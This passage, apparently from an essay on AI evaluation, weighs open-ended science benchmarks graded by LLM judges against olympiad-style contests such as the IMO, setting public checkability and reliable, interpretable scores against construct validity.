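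Marking becomes less certain as answers become more open-ended. A program can check a prediction, but DiscoverPhysics and EurekaBench rely on LLM judges to decide whether an explanation is good. TasteVal's tasks are kept private, which protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults.

### The case for contests

Contests do well on nearly all these points. They supply new problems and student results every year at almost no cost to the people who build AI benchmarks. The problems, solutions and often the marking schemes become public afterwards, so anyone can look for mistakes. Zhao and colleagues point out that experts can check a set of problems and an LLM judge once, then use them for many models, instead of marking each new model's answers by hand.

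A contest score is also easier to interpret. A score of 42 at the IMO means that a system solved every problem the students faced. EurekaBench's 29.8% depends on which questions the experts chose, how two LLM judges applied them, and the rule that breaking one constraint reduces the whole score to zero. If a model does badly, it is hard to tell whether the science, the scaffold or the marking was at fault.

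*Beyond Benchmarks* describes this as a conflict between construct validity and other things a good test needs, such as reliability and openness. Neither kind of test can replace the other. A thousand more contest problems would measure contest skill very precisely but wouldn't show whether a model repeats a surprising measurement. TasteVal's eight tasks can show that, but they can't measure precisely how much better one leading model is than another.
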